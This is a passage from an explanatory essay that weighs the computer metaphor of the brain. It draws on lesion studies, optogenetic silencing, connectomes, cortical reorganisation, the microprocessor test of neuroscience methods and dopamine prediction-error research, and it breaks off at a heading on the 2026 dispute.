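If a patient with brain damage fails task A but manages task B, task A may simply be harder. If a second patient, with damage elsewhere, fails task B but manages task A, difficulty alone can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

In 1994 Melvyn Goodale and colleagues tested how well two patients could tell apart and pick up smooth, irregular shapes like pebbles. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged D.F.'s brain, mainly in visual areas low on the sides. She could barely tell whether two shapes were the same, but when she picked one up, she put her finger and thumb in sensible places. R.V., whose damage was towards the top of the back of the brain, could tell the shapes apart but gripped them badly. If both women had lost part of a common pool of interchangeable tissue, whoever had lost more should have been worse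 at both tasks.

A double dissociation doesn't prove that the brain has a self-contained module for each ability. David Plaut produced one in 1995 by damaging different parts of an artificial network that had no separate module for either affected ability. But the location of the damage mattered in his network too, which is enough to contradict the cloud picture.

### Switching off one patch at a time

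Strokes and surgery do permanent damage, and the brain has time to adjust before anyone tests it. Silencing experiments avoid both problems. Researchers breed mice whose inhibitory neurons fire in response to blue light, then shine a laser through the skull at one spot. The inhibitory neurons suppress their neighbours within about a millimetre. Normal activity returns soon after the light goes off, so the same mouse can do one trial with that patch of cortex silenced and the next with it working.

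Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, used this method to compare where signals appear with where behaviour depends on them. The task resembled the wheel-turning task used for the brain-wide map, but patches could also appear on both sides or on neither. The mice had to choose the patch with higher contrast, or hold still if there was no patch. The researchers recorded activity across the upper surface of the cortex, then silenced 52 sites one at a time.

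| Region | Neurons that responded to a patch on the opposite side | Neurons that predicted a movement | Effect of silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 25% | 3% | Choices shifted away from the opposite side by 35% |
| Frontal area (secondary motor) | 6% | 12% | Same shift, by 22% |
| Primary motor cortex | Hardly any | 15% | No change in choices, but the wheel turned about 21% more slowly |
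| Primary touch cortex | Hardly any | 20% | No clear effect |

When the researchers silenced visual cortex or the frontal area, the mice behaved as if nothing had appeared on the opposite side. Silencing the two regions with the most movement signals did not make the mice any less likely to move, even with a stronger laser. Activity that predicts a movement can therefore appear in a region the movement doesn't depend on. This is a good reason not to treat the widespread signals in the brain-wide map as evidence that any region could have made the decision.

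Zatka-Haas and colleagues used brief pulses of light to silence each region at different times. Silencing visual cortex had an effect only until about 130 milliseconds after the patch appeared, while the frontal area was needed from roughly 50 to 175 milliseconds. They also built a model that predicted choices from a weighted sum of activity in the two regions, and fitted it to data from undisturbed mice. When they set one region's activity to zero, the model predicted roughly the mistakes that mice made when the laser silenced that region.

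The experiment doesn't rule out some redundancy. The laser silenced one side at a time, so the other side of motor cortex may have compensated, or the signal to move may be spread so widely that no single patch is essential. Zatka-Haas and colleagues say that researchers would have to silence several regions together to settle this. But no other region made up for the loss of visual cortex when it was silenced, although most of the brain was working normally.

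Other tasks give similar results. In *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination*, silencing primary visual cortex reduced three mice to 51% accuracy, about chance. Goldbach, Akitake and colleagues (2021) found in *Performance in even a simple perceptual task* that mice also needed secondary visual areas to notice a change in contrast, even though primary visual cortex already contained plenty of information about the change.

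Which regions matter depends on the task. In a navigation task, silencing visual and other areas towards the back of the cortex impaired performance most, and silencing areas towards the front impaired it much less (*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*). In *Fully autonomous mouse behavioral and optogenetic experiments in home-cage*, mice felt a pole with their whiskers, waited, then licked left or right to report its position. Silencing touch cortex mainly caused errors while they were feeling the pole, and silencing a frontal area mainly caused errors during the wait. These mice had trained themselves on an automatic device in their cages, yet they relied on the same two regions as mice trained by hand, so the task apparently isn't handled by whatever cortex is free.

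### The wiring of a fly

If neurons are interchangeable, it shouldn't matter much which ones connect. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps every neuron in the brain of one adult fruit fly. This map, or connectome, has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The neurons fall into more than 8,400 types, with an average of about 17 neurons per type. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* counts 2.7 million connections after leaving out the weakest, or about one in 7,200 of the more than 19 billion possible.

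Researchers can check whether this sparse network is random by comparing this fly with a second, in which an earlier project had mapped about 20,000 neurons more or less completely. The two flies had similar numbers of most cell types. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* reports that strong connections, those of more than ten synapses, are highly conserved, though their exact strengths vary a good deal.

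The main exception is the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells. Its most common type of cell is almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other, and some of its wiring looks close to random. A fly can't know in advance which smells will mean food, so it may help to have many similar cells, any of which can come to represent a useful smell. The mushroom body is probably the closest thing in the fly brain to a pool of interchangeable units, but it is still a specialised structure in a fixed place.

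### A cubic millimetre of mouse

A wiring diagram alone doesn't show that neurons do different things. Servers in a data centre have fixed cables too, but their jobs change from hour to hour. To connect wiring with function, researchers need to record neurons' activity and then map the wiring of the same neurons. Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for such a combined record of a cubic millimetre of brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes MICrONS, a project that has come close to producing one. The team recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then cut that part of its brain into nearly 28,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

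Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to ask how neurons end up with their partners. They took 148 neurons and compared three groups of other cells for each:

- neurons that it connected to
- near misses, whose branches came within five thousandths of a millimetre of its axon without forming a synapse
- other neurons in the same region, which its axon did not approach

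A neuron's responses to videos were most similar to those of its partners, less similar to those of the near misses, and least similar to those of the rest. This held within and between brain areas. The comparison with the near misses matters most because if axons connected to whatever they passed, the near misses' responses would be as similar to the neuron's as its partners' were. At this scale, connections depended on what the neurons responded to, not on the distance between their preferred places in the mouse's field of view.

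The rule is only a tendency. The correlation between the similarity of two connected neurons and the size of their synapse was 0.032, so similarity accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in size. The data also come from a single mouse. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) found the same preference with other measures of similarity, but in the same mouse.

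Weak preferences can still matter when there are thousands of synapses. Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network to classify images, and similar units in it became more likely to connect. Cutting the connections between similar units hurt its performance more than cutting equally strong connections chosen at random. This shows that such wiring can be useful, but not that the mouse uses it the same way.

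The finding doesn't show how the neurons came to differ. Neurons that happen to fire together may strengthen their connections, so the neurons could have been much more interchangeable before the mouse had seen anything. The wiring is therefore stronger evidence against the cloud picture of an adult brain than of a newborn one.

### Distance takes time and space

A job can run almost anywhere in a data centre partly because signals travel fast. Light crosses 100 metres of optical fibre in half a millionth of a second. A spike in a thin, uninsulated axon covers only about a metre a second. It takes a thousandth of a second to travel a millimetre and a tenth of a second to travel 10 centimetres, which is about as long as the first spikes take to get from the eye through the whole chain of visual areas.

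Axons with a fatty insulating layer carry signals faster, and their speed rises roughly in proportion to their thickness. But an axon twice as thick takes up four times the volume. Even an axon a thousandth of a millimetre across and 10 centimetres long has more than 40 times the volume of a typical cell body. Marr was right that biological wires are easy to add, but they need space and energy that the brain could use for something else.

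Neurons that exchange many signals therefore do better close together. In *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, a model in which connections become exponentially rarer with distance predicts much of how the fly's brain regions connect. Distance also affects what a circuit can compute. A sound reaches a person's nearer ear at most about 0.7 milliseconds before the other. An extra millimetre of thin axon on one side would delay the signal from that side by more than that, so a circuit that compares arrival times can't simply move to spare tissue.

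### When one sense seems to take over another's cortex

The hard cases for this argument come from animals and people whose senses or limbs have changed. In experiments on newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the relay that normally serves hearing. When the ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to edges at particular angles and formed a map of those angles like the one in visual cortex.

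The ferrets also used this cortex to see. They had learned to give one response to lights and another to sounds, and they gave the light response to a light that only the rewired pathway could detect. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals mostly stopped noticing such lights but still detected sounds.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that even this is not a change of function. For them, an area has truly reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and influences behaviour by doing so. They accept that the ferrets' cortex had a new input and a new map, but argue that noticing a light doesn't require a map of angles. A general ability to detect signals, which auditory cortex already has, would be enough.

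This seems to understate what the ferrets could see. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported in 2000 that the ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. That takes more than noticing a light, although it doesn't show that the ferrets used the map of angles either.

Makin and Krakauer's explanation also partly supports the cloud picture. They quote the original researchers' suggestion that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations whatever their input. If so, one patch of sensory cortex could do some of another's work. But the ferrets' cortex took on a new function only after surgery in the first days of life and months of growth, whereas a server needs only new instructions.

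### Visual cortex in blind people

In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to touch and speech without any surgical rewiring. Some of this activity helps them read Braille. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity at the back of the head, and people who had been blind since early life made more mistakes reading Braille. The pulses did not disturb touch in sighted people in the same way. In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged both sides of her visual cortex, although she could still feel the dots.

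Makin and Krakauer think such cases reveal abilities the cortex already had. In their view, most of the cortex receives some input from several senses, and losing one sense strengthens the others' existing connections. Their clearest example is a study of mice that had lost the patch of touch cortex serving one whisker. Some neurons in neighbouring patches already responded to that whisker. When the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, forcing the mice to rely on that one, these neurons responded more strongly, but no additional neurons began to respond to it.

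A standard type of brain map shows only the strongest response in each patch of cortex, so it can make a change like this look like a takeover. For example, a patch might respond with strength 60 to the hand and 40 to the lips, so the map labels it "hand". After the hand is amputated, the response to the hand disappears and the map labels the patch "lips", even though its response to the lips is still 40.

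A 2008 experiment by Lotfi Merabet and colleagues supports the idea of hidden connections. They blindfolded sighted people for five days while teaching them Braille. Their visual cortex began to respond to touch, and the response was gone a day after the blindfolds came off. Long new nerve fibres could hardly have grown and vanished so fast.

Defenders of reorganisation reply that some of the new abilities are too unlike vision to have been there all along. Marina Bedny argued in 2017 that visual cortex in blind people responds to the grammar of sentences and to the difficulty of sums. She takes this as evidence that human cortex is "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that an area can develop any of a wide range of unrelated functions. Makin and Krakauer can answer that these tasks draw on some more general operation the area could already perform, but this is hard to test until someone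 specifies the operation, because almost any new ability could be explained that way.

A better test is to look for the same ability in people who can see. In 2023 Anna Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues reported that spoken language activates primary visual cortex in sighted people too. This supports Makin and Krakauer, though visual cortex could respond to speech without analyzing grammar. The question seems open for language in blind people.

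### Amputation and other changes to the body

The case for reorganisation is weaker in adults who lose a limb. Herta Flor and colleagues linked phantom pain, which seems to come from the missing limb, to the maps of neighbouring body parts spreading into that limb's area of cortex. According to *The Stochastic Entanglement and Phantom Motor Execution Hypotheses*, they also found that this spread shrank in a few patients whose pain decreased. But *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (Makin, Scholz and colleagues, 2015) found no relation between phantom pain and remapping. In 2025 Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues reported scans of three people before and after they lost an arm. The map of the hand stayed much the same for up to five years, and the map of the lips did not spread into it.

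Clinical researchers continue to report changes in the brain's motor maps. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* describes patients who had an elbow muscle surgically rerouted to give them a grip. As they learned to use it, brain activity for that muscle moved towards the hand area, though the study included very few patients. *Beyond motor recovery*, a review on facial paralysis, reports that motor maps of the affected side of the face grow, and that the changes are larger in people with worse symptoms. Both findings could reflect stronger use of existing connections, so neither contradicts Makin and Krakauer.

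Bedny thinks that a brain area's connections limit what it can become and that the area specialises during development, so even on her view the areas of an adult brain aren't interchangeable. An adult who loses the visual cortex on one side in a stroke usually loses sight in the opposite half of the visual field, often permanently, even though plenty of healthy cortex remains.

### An internet of specialised parts

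The internet is a better comparison for the brain than the cloud in several ways. A sender's computer breaks each message into small packets and labels every packet with its destination. Machines called routers read the label and pass the packet on, and they can use another line if one is busy or broken. A bank's server and a weather station can both use this system even though neither can do the other's work.

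Graham proposes that the brain needs similar tricks, such as dividing messages into chunks of a fixed size. He doesn't expect the brain to work exactly like the internet, and he wants to add the internet metaphor to the computer metaphor because he thinks brains both compute and communicate. His proposal avoids the cloud picture's main fault because it allows each region to have its own job. It also explains how a brain could tolerate damage to its connections but suffer badly from damage to a particular region.

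Some of Lashley's less famous results fit this surprisingly well. He found that cuts between areas of a rat's cortex rarely caused visible symptoms unless they also destroyed a lot of tissue. He also cut halfway through the spinal cord from one side and, lower down, halfway through from the other, severing every long fibre from the brain to the limbs. Three months later the rats could walk in a coordinated way and direct their limbs in response to a touch on the head. In 2008 Grégoire Courtine and colleagues saw a similar recovery in mice and traced it to short connections that relay signals past the cuts.

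These animals did find another route, but it took weeks, while internet routers can redirect traffic in seconds or less. Their recovery may also have depended on strengthening connections, which is closer to learning than to routing.

There is better evidence that brains can quickly change which signals have an effect. When a reach begins, for example, activity in motor cortex stops cancelling out at the output. João Semedo and colleagues found in 2019 that only some patterns of activity in a monkey's primary visual cortex were related to activity in the next visual area. A region could therefore send a message to one target and not another by changing its pattern of activity, without any label on the message.

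Graham's more specific idea of packets has much less support. A spike is the same pulse wherever it goes, and it travels down every branch of its axon, so an address would have to lie in the timing or combination of spikes. Neuroscientists have not found an address of this kind that later neurons use to forward the rest of the message.

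## Whether the metaphor has misled brain research

The brain has no central processor and few interchangeable parts, but researchers can learn from a comparison that is partly false, as Helmholtz did from the telegraph. To show that the computer metaphor has misled researchers, critics must identify a specific harm. The metaphor might have given researchers false expectations that they were slow to give up. It might have led them to neglect an important question because it is awkward to ask in computing terms. Or they might rely on methods that seem to explain the brain but fail on a system that people already understand.

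False expectations led experimenters to spend decades recording from the wrong cells in the lateral superior olive. But every theory misleads some people, so one case is weak evidence that the metaphor has misled the field. Research methods are easier to test, because engineers can supply a system they understand completely.

### Neuroscience's methods on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran this test on the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in Atari's early game console. Enthusiasts had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so that a program could simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording therefore had a perfect connectome, or wiring diagram, and could record every unit at every moment and damage any part. They treated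 the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip carries out stored instructions one after another, and smaller circuits, such as adders, perform the operations within each step. They wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to this explanation.

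They began by disabling one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might destroy a small piece of brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 or so mattered for only one or two games. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, but a careless researcher could mistake one for a Donkey Kong transistor if the other two games don't need its circuit while starting up.

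Jonas and Kording next computed tuning curves, counting each switch from off to on as a spike and comparing each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they present has any direct role in setting it. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game, and so did the picture.

Finally, they looked for a few shared signals underlying the activity of all the transistors, much as researchers do with neural populations. They described the chip's activity during Space Invaders with six such signals and compared these with 25 signals already known to engineers. Two followed the chip's clock, which keeps its steps in time, and one followed the switching between reading from memory and writing to it. These findings are correct, but someone who knew only this would not know that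 the chip follows instructions.

Other analyses gave results that looked surprisingly like those from brains. For example, average activity in small areas of the chip had rhythms, but these were by-products of the chip's work and revealed little about it. Jonas and Kording also tried Granger analysis, which Findling and colleagues used to trace expectations through the mouse brain. It correctly indicated that the chip's registers, small stores inside the processor, affect the accumulator, which holds running totals. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

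### The metaphor or the methods?

The experiment cannot show that computing terms are wrong for the chip, because the chip is a computer and its correct explanation uses those terms. Jonas and Kording blame the methods, arguing that more data alone will not produce understanding and that neuroscientists should try their methods on known systems before trusting them on brains. A better idea of computing might even have helped, since Jonas and Kording suggest that someone who understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to one part of the chip might find an adder.

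The result does support Brette's complaint about neural codes. When neuroscientists say that a cell "encodes" brightness, they seem to be describing its function, but the five transistors show that a unit can be tuned to brightness and have a different function. To that extent, the vocabulary makes it easier to mistake a correlation for an explanation.

A general-purpose processor is also an unusually hard case for these methods. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program on the cartridge, so damaging the chip could not reveal the difference. Brains store much of what they have learned in the same circuits that use it, and Jonas and Kording accept that a mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip. They add that damaging transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation. Many animal experiments, including the silencing experiments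 on mice, are closer to that situation.

The problem doesn't seem to depend on the computer metaphor either, since systems with thousands of interacting parts are hard to understand however they are described. Jonas and Kording took their idea from a 2002 essay in which the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether biologists could fix a radio with the methods they use on cells. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene activity in single cells, compares that field to the chip experiment because biologists have collected a great deal of data but often can't explain how the genes control one another.

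### A dollar bill drawn from memory

In his 2016 Aeon essay *The empty brain*, the psychologist Robert Epstein rejected the computing vocabulary altogether. He wrote that people are not born with representations, algorithms or memories and never develop them. His main evidence is a classroom exercise in which a student draws a dollar bill from memory, then draws it again with a real bill taped to the board. The first drawing is typically much worse, although the student has seen thousands of dollar bills. Epstein argues that if her brain had stored a representation of the bill, she could have retrieved it and drawn from it. In his view, seeing dollar bills has only changed her brain so that she can partly relive the experience.

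The exercise rules out a perfect copy that the student can consult at will, but it doesn't rule out stored information. Suppose an observer knows she was drawing one of eight equally likely banknotes and can tell from her poor drawing which one it was. The observer gains 3 bits of information. The student had no banknote in sight, so those bits must have come from something that earlier banknotes left in her brain. Epstein himself expects that a person who had never seen a dollar bill would draw something quite different.

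Computers don't always keep perfect copies either. A compressed photograph loses some detail, and Hopfield's network, which stores memories in its connections, can restore them with mistakes. People may also draw banknotes badly because they never needed the details. In 1979 Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams found that fewer than half of the Americans they tested could pick out the correct drawing of a penny from 15 versions.

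People remember much more when they pay attention. In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each. When shown pairs of pictures afterwards, people picked the one they had seen 87% of the time even when both showed the same object in different states. Small differences between the pictures must therefore have had lasting effects on their brains.

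Neuroscientists have also found some of the cells involved in particular memories. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues labelled the hippocampal cells that were active while mice learned to fear a box. When the researchers later activated those cells with light, the mice froze in a different box that they had no reason to fear.

Epstein could accept all this and call it an orderly change in the brain. But when most neuroscientists say that a brain has stored a memory, they mean little more than a lasting change that carries information about the past and affects later behaviour. His objection does hold against a stricter meaning, in which the brain stores an exact copy and retrieves it by its address. Gallistel is one of the few researchers who defend a view close to that.

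Epstein also thinks the metaphor rests on a bad argument: computers behave intelligently and process information, so everything that behaves intelligently must process information. That argument is invalid, but supporters of the metaphor generally use different ones. Von Neumann started from the all-or-nothing spike, McCulloch and Pitts from logic, and Gallistel from the way animals navigate.

Epstein challenged researchers at a leading institute to explain intelligent behaviour without computing terms, and months later they still had no answer. He takes this as a sign of how hard people find it to think without the metaphor, but the terms may be hard to give up because they are useful.

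### Marcus on outdated computers

Critics often say that brains are parallel and analog, while computers are serial and digital. Marcus replied in The New York Times that this describes only one kind of computer. Even early desktop machines had a separate hard drive controller that worked alongside the main processor, and graphics chips now do many calculations at once. Most early computers were analog. Some critics add that computers have no emotions. Marcus answered that the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, seems to combine signals and turn inputs into outputs much as other regions do.

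Marcus is right about the contrasts, but his replies only answer objections to the comparison and don't show that it is useful. He seems aware of this, because he wrote that the real benefit would come from using the idea to guide research. With Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean, he proposed comparing the brain to a field programmable gate array, a chip made of many small blocks that engineers can set up for different tasks. One block might do arithmetic while another looks things up in a table. The brain might likewise combine a limited set of basic operations, such as putting things in sequence or routing information.

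This claim is more useful than "the brain is a computer", because researchers can look for the blocks and might fail to find them. The neural router model described earlier is one attempt to explain how a brain could connect specialised parts in new combinations. In *Is the Brain a Computer?*, Halassa gives an example of a basic operation in a real circuit, where fewer than fifty neurons appear to perform phasor arithmetic, a way of calculating with quantities that have both a size and an angle.

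### Simplifying without believing the simplification

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, takes a position between Epstein's and Marcus's. She used to build computational models of cells in the visual system. Cooperrider (2026) writes in *Why the brain is not a computer*, which introduces an interview with Chirimuuta, that she sees the comparison with computers as one way scientists simplify what they study. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she argues that brains are too complicated to study without such simplifications, but that a successful model doesn't show that the brain is a computer.

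Passengers find a map of an underground railway useful partly because it leaves out the real distances and bends in the track, and nobody concludes from its usefulness that the tunnels are straight. Similarly, a model that treats a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs may predict the neuron's responses well because it ignores thousands of chemical details. Some of those details might matter for other questions, such as how a drug works or how the cell changes with age.

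Chirimuuta's argument applies to every scientific model, so it doesn't count against computational models in particular. The underground map still has to show the stations in the right order. Similarly, a model that correctly predicts the result of a new experiment probably has something in common with the brain. Chirimuuta argues that researchers still have to find out what the model and the brain have in common.

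Cobb, who wrote the history of telegraphs and nerves mentioned earlier, argues in *The Idea of the Brain* (2020) that every metaphor eventually limits people's thinking more than it helps. He suspects that the computer metaphor may be close to that point and sees the present debate as a possible sign of it, but he doesn't claim to know what would replace it. The debate is weak evidence, since people have argued about this metaphor for more than half a century while discoveries continued. A better example from Cobb is the circuit of about thirty neurons that drives the lobster's stomach. Researchers have known its wiring for decades but still can't fully explain its rhythms. As with the chip, though, this may only show that a wiring diagram isn't enough to explain a circuit.

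In *Why the brain is not a computer, and why it matters*, the neuroscientist Francesco Battaglia argues more broadly that ideas such as information and optimisation have shaped what neuroscientists study and which projects get funded, and that they encourage people to see human beings as algorithms. This could well be true, but to support it he would need to identify the research that the metaphor crowded out.

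### Acting in order to perceive

The best-documented example of a question the metaphor may have led researchers to neglect is how animals control their actions from moment to moment. In the usual computing picture, the brain receives input, processes it and produces behaviour. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has argued since the 1990s that this picture is wrong about the purpose of behaviour, because an animal acts to change its own input. A cold lizard, for example, moves into the sun and stops when it feels warm enough. Cisek contributed to *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the mind* (Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues, 2022), in which eight groups of researchers each propose a replacement. The paper defines a control system as one that regulates its input variables by giving suitable output commands.

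Most laboratory tasks hide this loop. A trial starts with a picture or sound and ends with a response that has almost no effect on what the animal perceives next. This makes it natural to assume that the brain identifies the stimulus, makes a decision and only then plans a movement. In 2005 Cisek and John Kalaska tested this assumption on monkeys that saw two possible targets but did not yet know which was correct. Neurons for both directions were active together in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. When a cue revealed the correct target, only the activity for that direction continued. The monkeys had apparently begun to prepare two movements before they could decide between them.

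Catching a ball is a more familiar case and Epstein's favourite example. A player could estimate the ball's speed and angle, calculate where it will land, and run there. In 1995 Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed that players instead run so that the ball keeps a certain visual relationship to its surroundings. A simpler version, which Seville Chapman published in 1968, covers balls hit straight towards the player. Suppose a ball lands 80 metres from the batter after 4 seconds. The table shows the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the player, ignoring air resistance. This ratio measures how high the ball appears in the player's view.

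| Time | Player at the landing point | Player 10 metres too far forward | Player 10 metres too far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 2 seconds | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 3 seconds | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

For a player standing at the landing point, the number rises by 0.25 every second. If the player is too far forward, it rises faster and faster, and if the player is too far back, the rise slows down. A player who backs up when the rise speeds up and runs forward when it slows will reach the right place without working out where that is.

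A player using McBeath's method still needs a brain that detects how the ball's apparent movement is changing and uses this to control the legs, so Epstein goes too far in calling the method completely free of computations and representations. On Bechtel's account, the signal that guides the legs is a representation, like the arm angle in Watt's governor. But the example shows how the usual picture can mislead. A researcher who assumed that players calculate a landing point might spend years looking for neurons that represent it.

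Control doesn't remove the need for prediction either. In 2015 Matteo Mischiati and colleagues found that dragonflies chasing prey turn their heads to compensate for their own body movements, and do so too quickly to be reacting to what they see. The dragonflies seem to predict how their movements will shift the image of the prey.

The computer metaphor is only partly to blame for the neglect of control in research on perception and decisions. Norbert Wiener and others developed cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, in the same years as the first computers and often in the same circles. Researchers on movement have used control theory for decades. In Brain Inspired's *BI 219 Xaq Pitkow* (2025), Pitkow, a computational neuroscientist, gives a practical reason for using simple tasks. Researchers need to control what happens in an experiment, and they have had too little data to make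 sense of an animal climbing trees or playing with others. Tasks have become more complex as recordings have grown.

The other replacements for the computer metaphor in Kelty-Stephen and colleagues' paper are less developed. One group compares the brain to a glass that resonates when a singer hits the right note, because the brain's activity comes to match patterns in what the animal perceives. Another compares it to a dissipative structure, an ordered pattern, such as a whirlpool, that lasts only while energy flows through it. Others write about cascades of activity or call the brain a fractal antenna, and one group keeps the word "computation" but redefines it. In the introduction, Kelty-Stephen and colleagues call the computer metaphor valuable and fruitful, and concede that its rivals have a long way to go before they displace it.

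### What dopamine neurons predict

One of the metaphor's greatest successes concerns dopamine, a chemical released by certain neurons in the midbrain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces this work back to research on animals, not computers. In the 1960s Leon Kamin discovered that rats learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the outcome perfectly, an effect he called blocking. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it by proposing that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them, but their model ignored the timing of events within each trial.

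In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned the idea into an algorithm that updates its predictions from moment to moment. It calculates a reward prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the future reward that the learner expects in its present situation, V(next) is what it expects one step later, and r is the reward it receives in between. γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes delayed rewards count for less. The learner raises V(now) by a fraction of δ when δ is positive, meaning that things have turned out better than expected, and lowers it in the same way when δ is negative.

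Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 follows one step later. For simplicity, let γ be 1 and let the learner correct half of each error. Before the light comes on, the learner predicts no reward.

| Trial | δ when the light comes on | δ when the juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
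| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Next trial, but no juice | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

With practice, the error moves from the juice to the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is negative at the moment the juice was due.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in 1997 that many dopamine neurons in monkeys behave this way. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* reports that the neurons fired more when the monkeys received unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a visual cue predicted the juice, the neurons responded to the cue instead of the juice. When expected juice did not come, the neurons fired less than usual. Between 55 and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons showed this pattern, and *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites about two dozen papers on monkeys in support of it.

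Schultz had been recording from these neurons for more than a decade before 1997, so the theory partly explained results he already had. Later experiments tested its predictions. If prediction errors drive learning, an artificial burst of dopamine activity at the time of a fully expected reward should undo blocking. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to produce such bursts in rats, and the rats learned about the new cue. In 2015 Neir Eshel and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice subtract expected reward from received reward, as in the formula, and that neighbouring inhibitory neurons supply part of what they subtract. Brette asks those who claim that the brain runs an algorithm to identify its elementary operations, and this subtraction is at least a candidate for one.

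### Trouble for the formula

Not all dopamine neurons follow the rule. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* reports that some dopamine neurons in rats fire more, rather than less, when an expected reward fails to come. Even when the average follows the rule, many individual cells may not. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, only 13 of 44 rat neurons changed their firing significantly for unexpected rewards and 7 for missing ones. Dopamine release can also climb steadily while an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simplest version of the theory implies no error then. Dudhabhate and Costa note that a different assumption about how value rises near the goal can account for these ramps. But *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* found that the ramps depend on the time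 between trials, which that assumption doesn't obviously explain.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) pose a more basic challenge in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They taught thirsty mice that a tone meant sugar water. Mice with one minute between trials needed 94 trials on average before they began to lick in response to the tone, while mice with ten minutes between trials needed only 8.8. Both groups therefore took about an hour and a half, although the second had about a tenth as many trials. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials in the second group, 3.6 instead of 36. In the formula's usual form, the fraction of the error that the learner corrects is a free setting, so the theory does not imply that it should grow in proportion to the time between rewards.

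Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which an animal that receives a reward looks back and learns which cues tend to come before rewards, instead of learning what tends to follow each cue. The two accounts can be hard to tell apart. In one experiment, Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards, which weakened their response to a cue they had already learned. The response weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when another cue announced them, which seems to favour the prediction-error account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* answers that the mice may have treated the two cues as partly the same, and that the backward-looking model can also explain the result if they did.

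Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, object to how earlier models handle time. To use the formula, a brain has to track how long ago a cue appeared. In earlier models, each cue came with a ready-made set of timers, which would be impractical for an animal that may encounter any number of cues. Cone and colleagues propose that the animal learns the timing as well. *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* still calls the link between the algorithm and dopamine "one of the great triumphs of computational neuroscience", but adds that the standard account faces growing difficulties.

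This history is the opposite of what critics of the metaphor would expect. An algorithm made precise predictions, many of them correct, and its failures were clear enough for researchers to measure. The theory's main rivals are also computational models. Chirimuuta's caution still applies, because dopamine neurons could follow the formula closely without the brain carrying out separate steps as a computer does. Some of the credit also belongs to the psychologists who discovered blocking by studying rats.

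### The dispute in 2026

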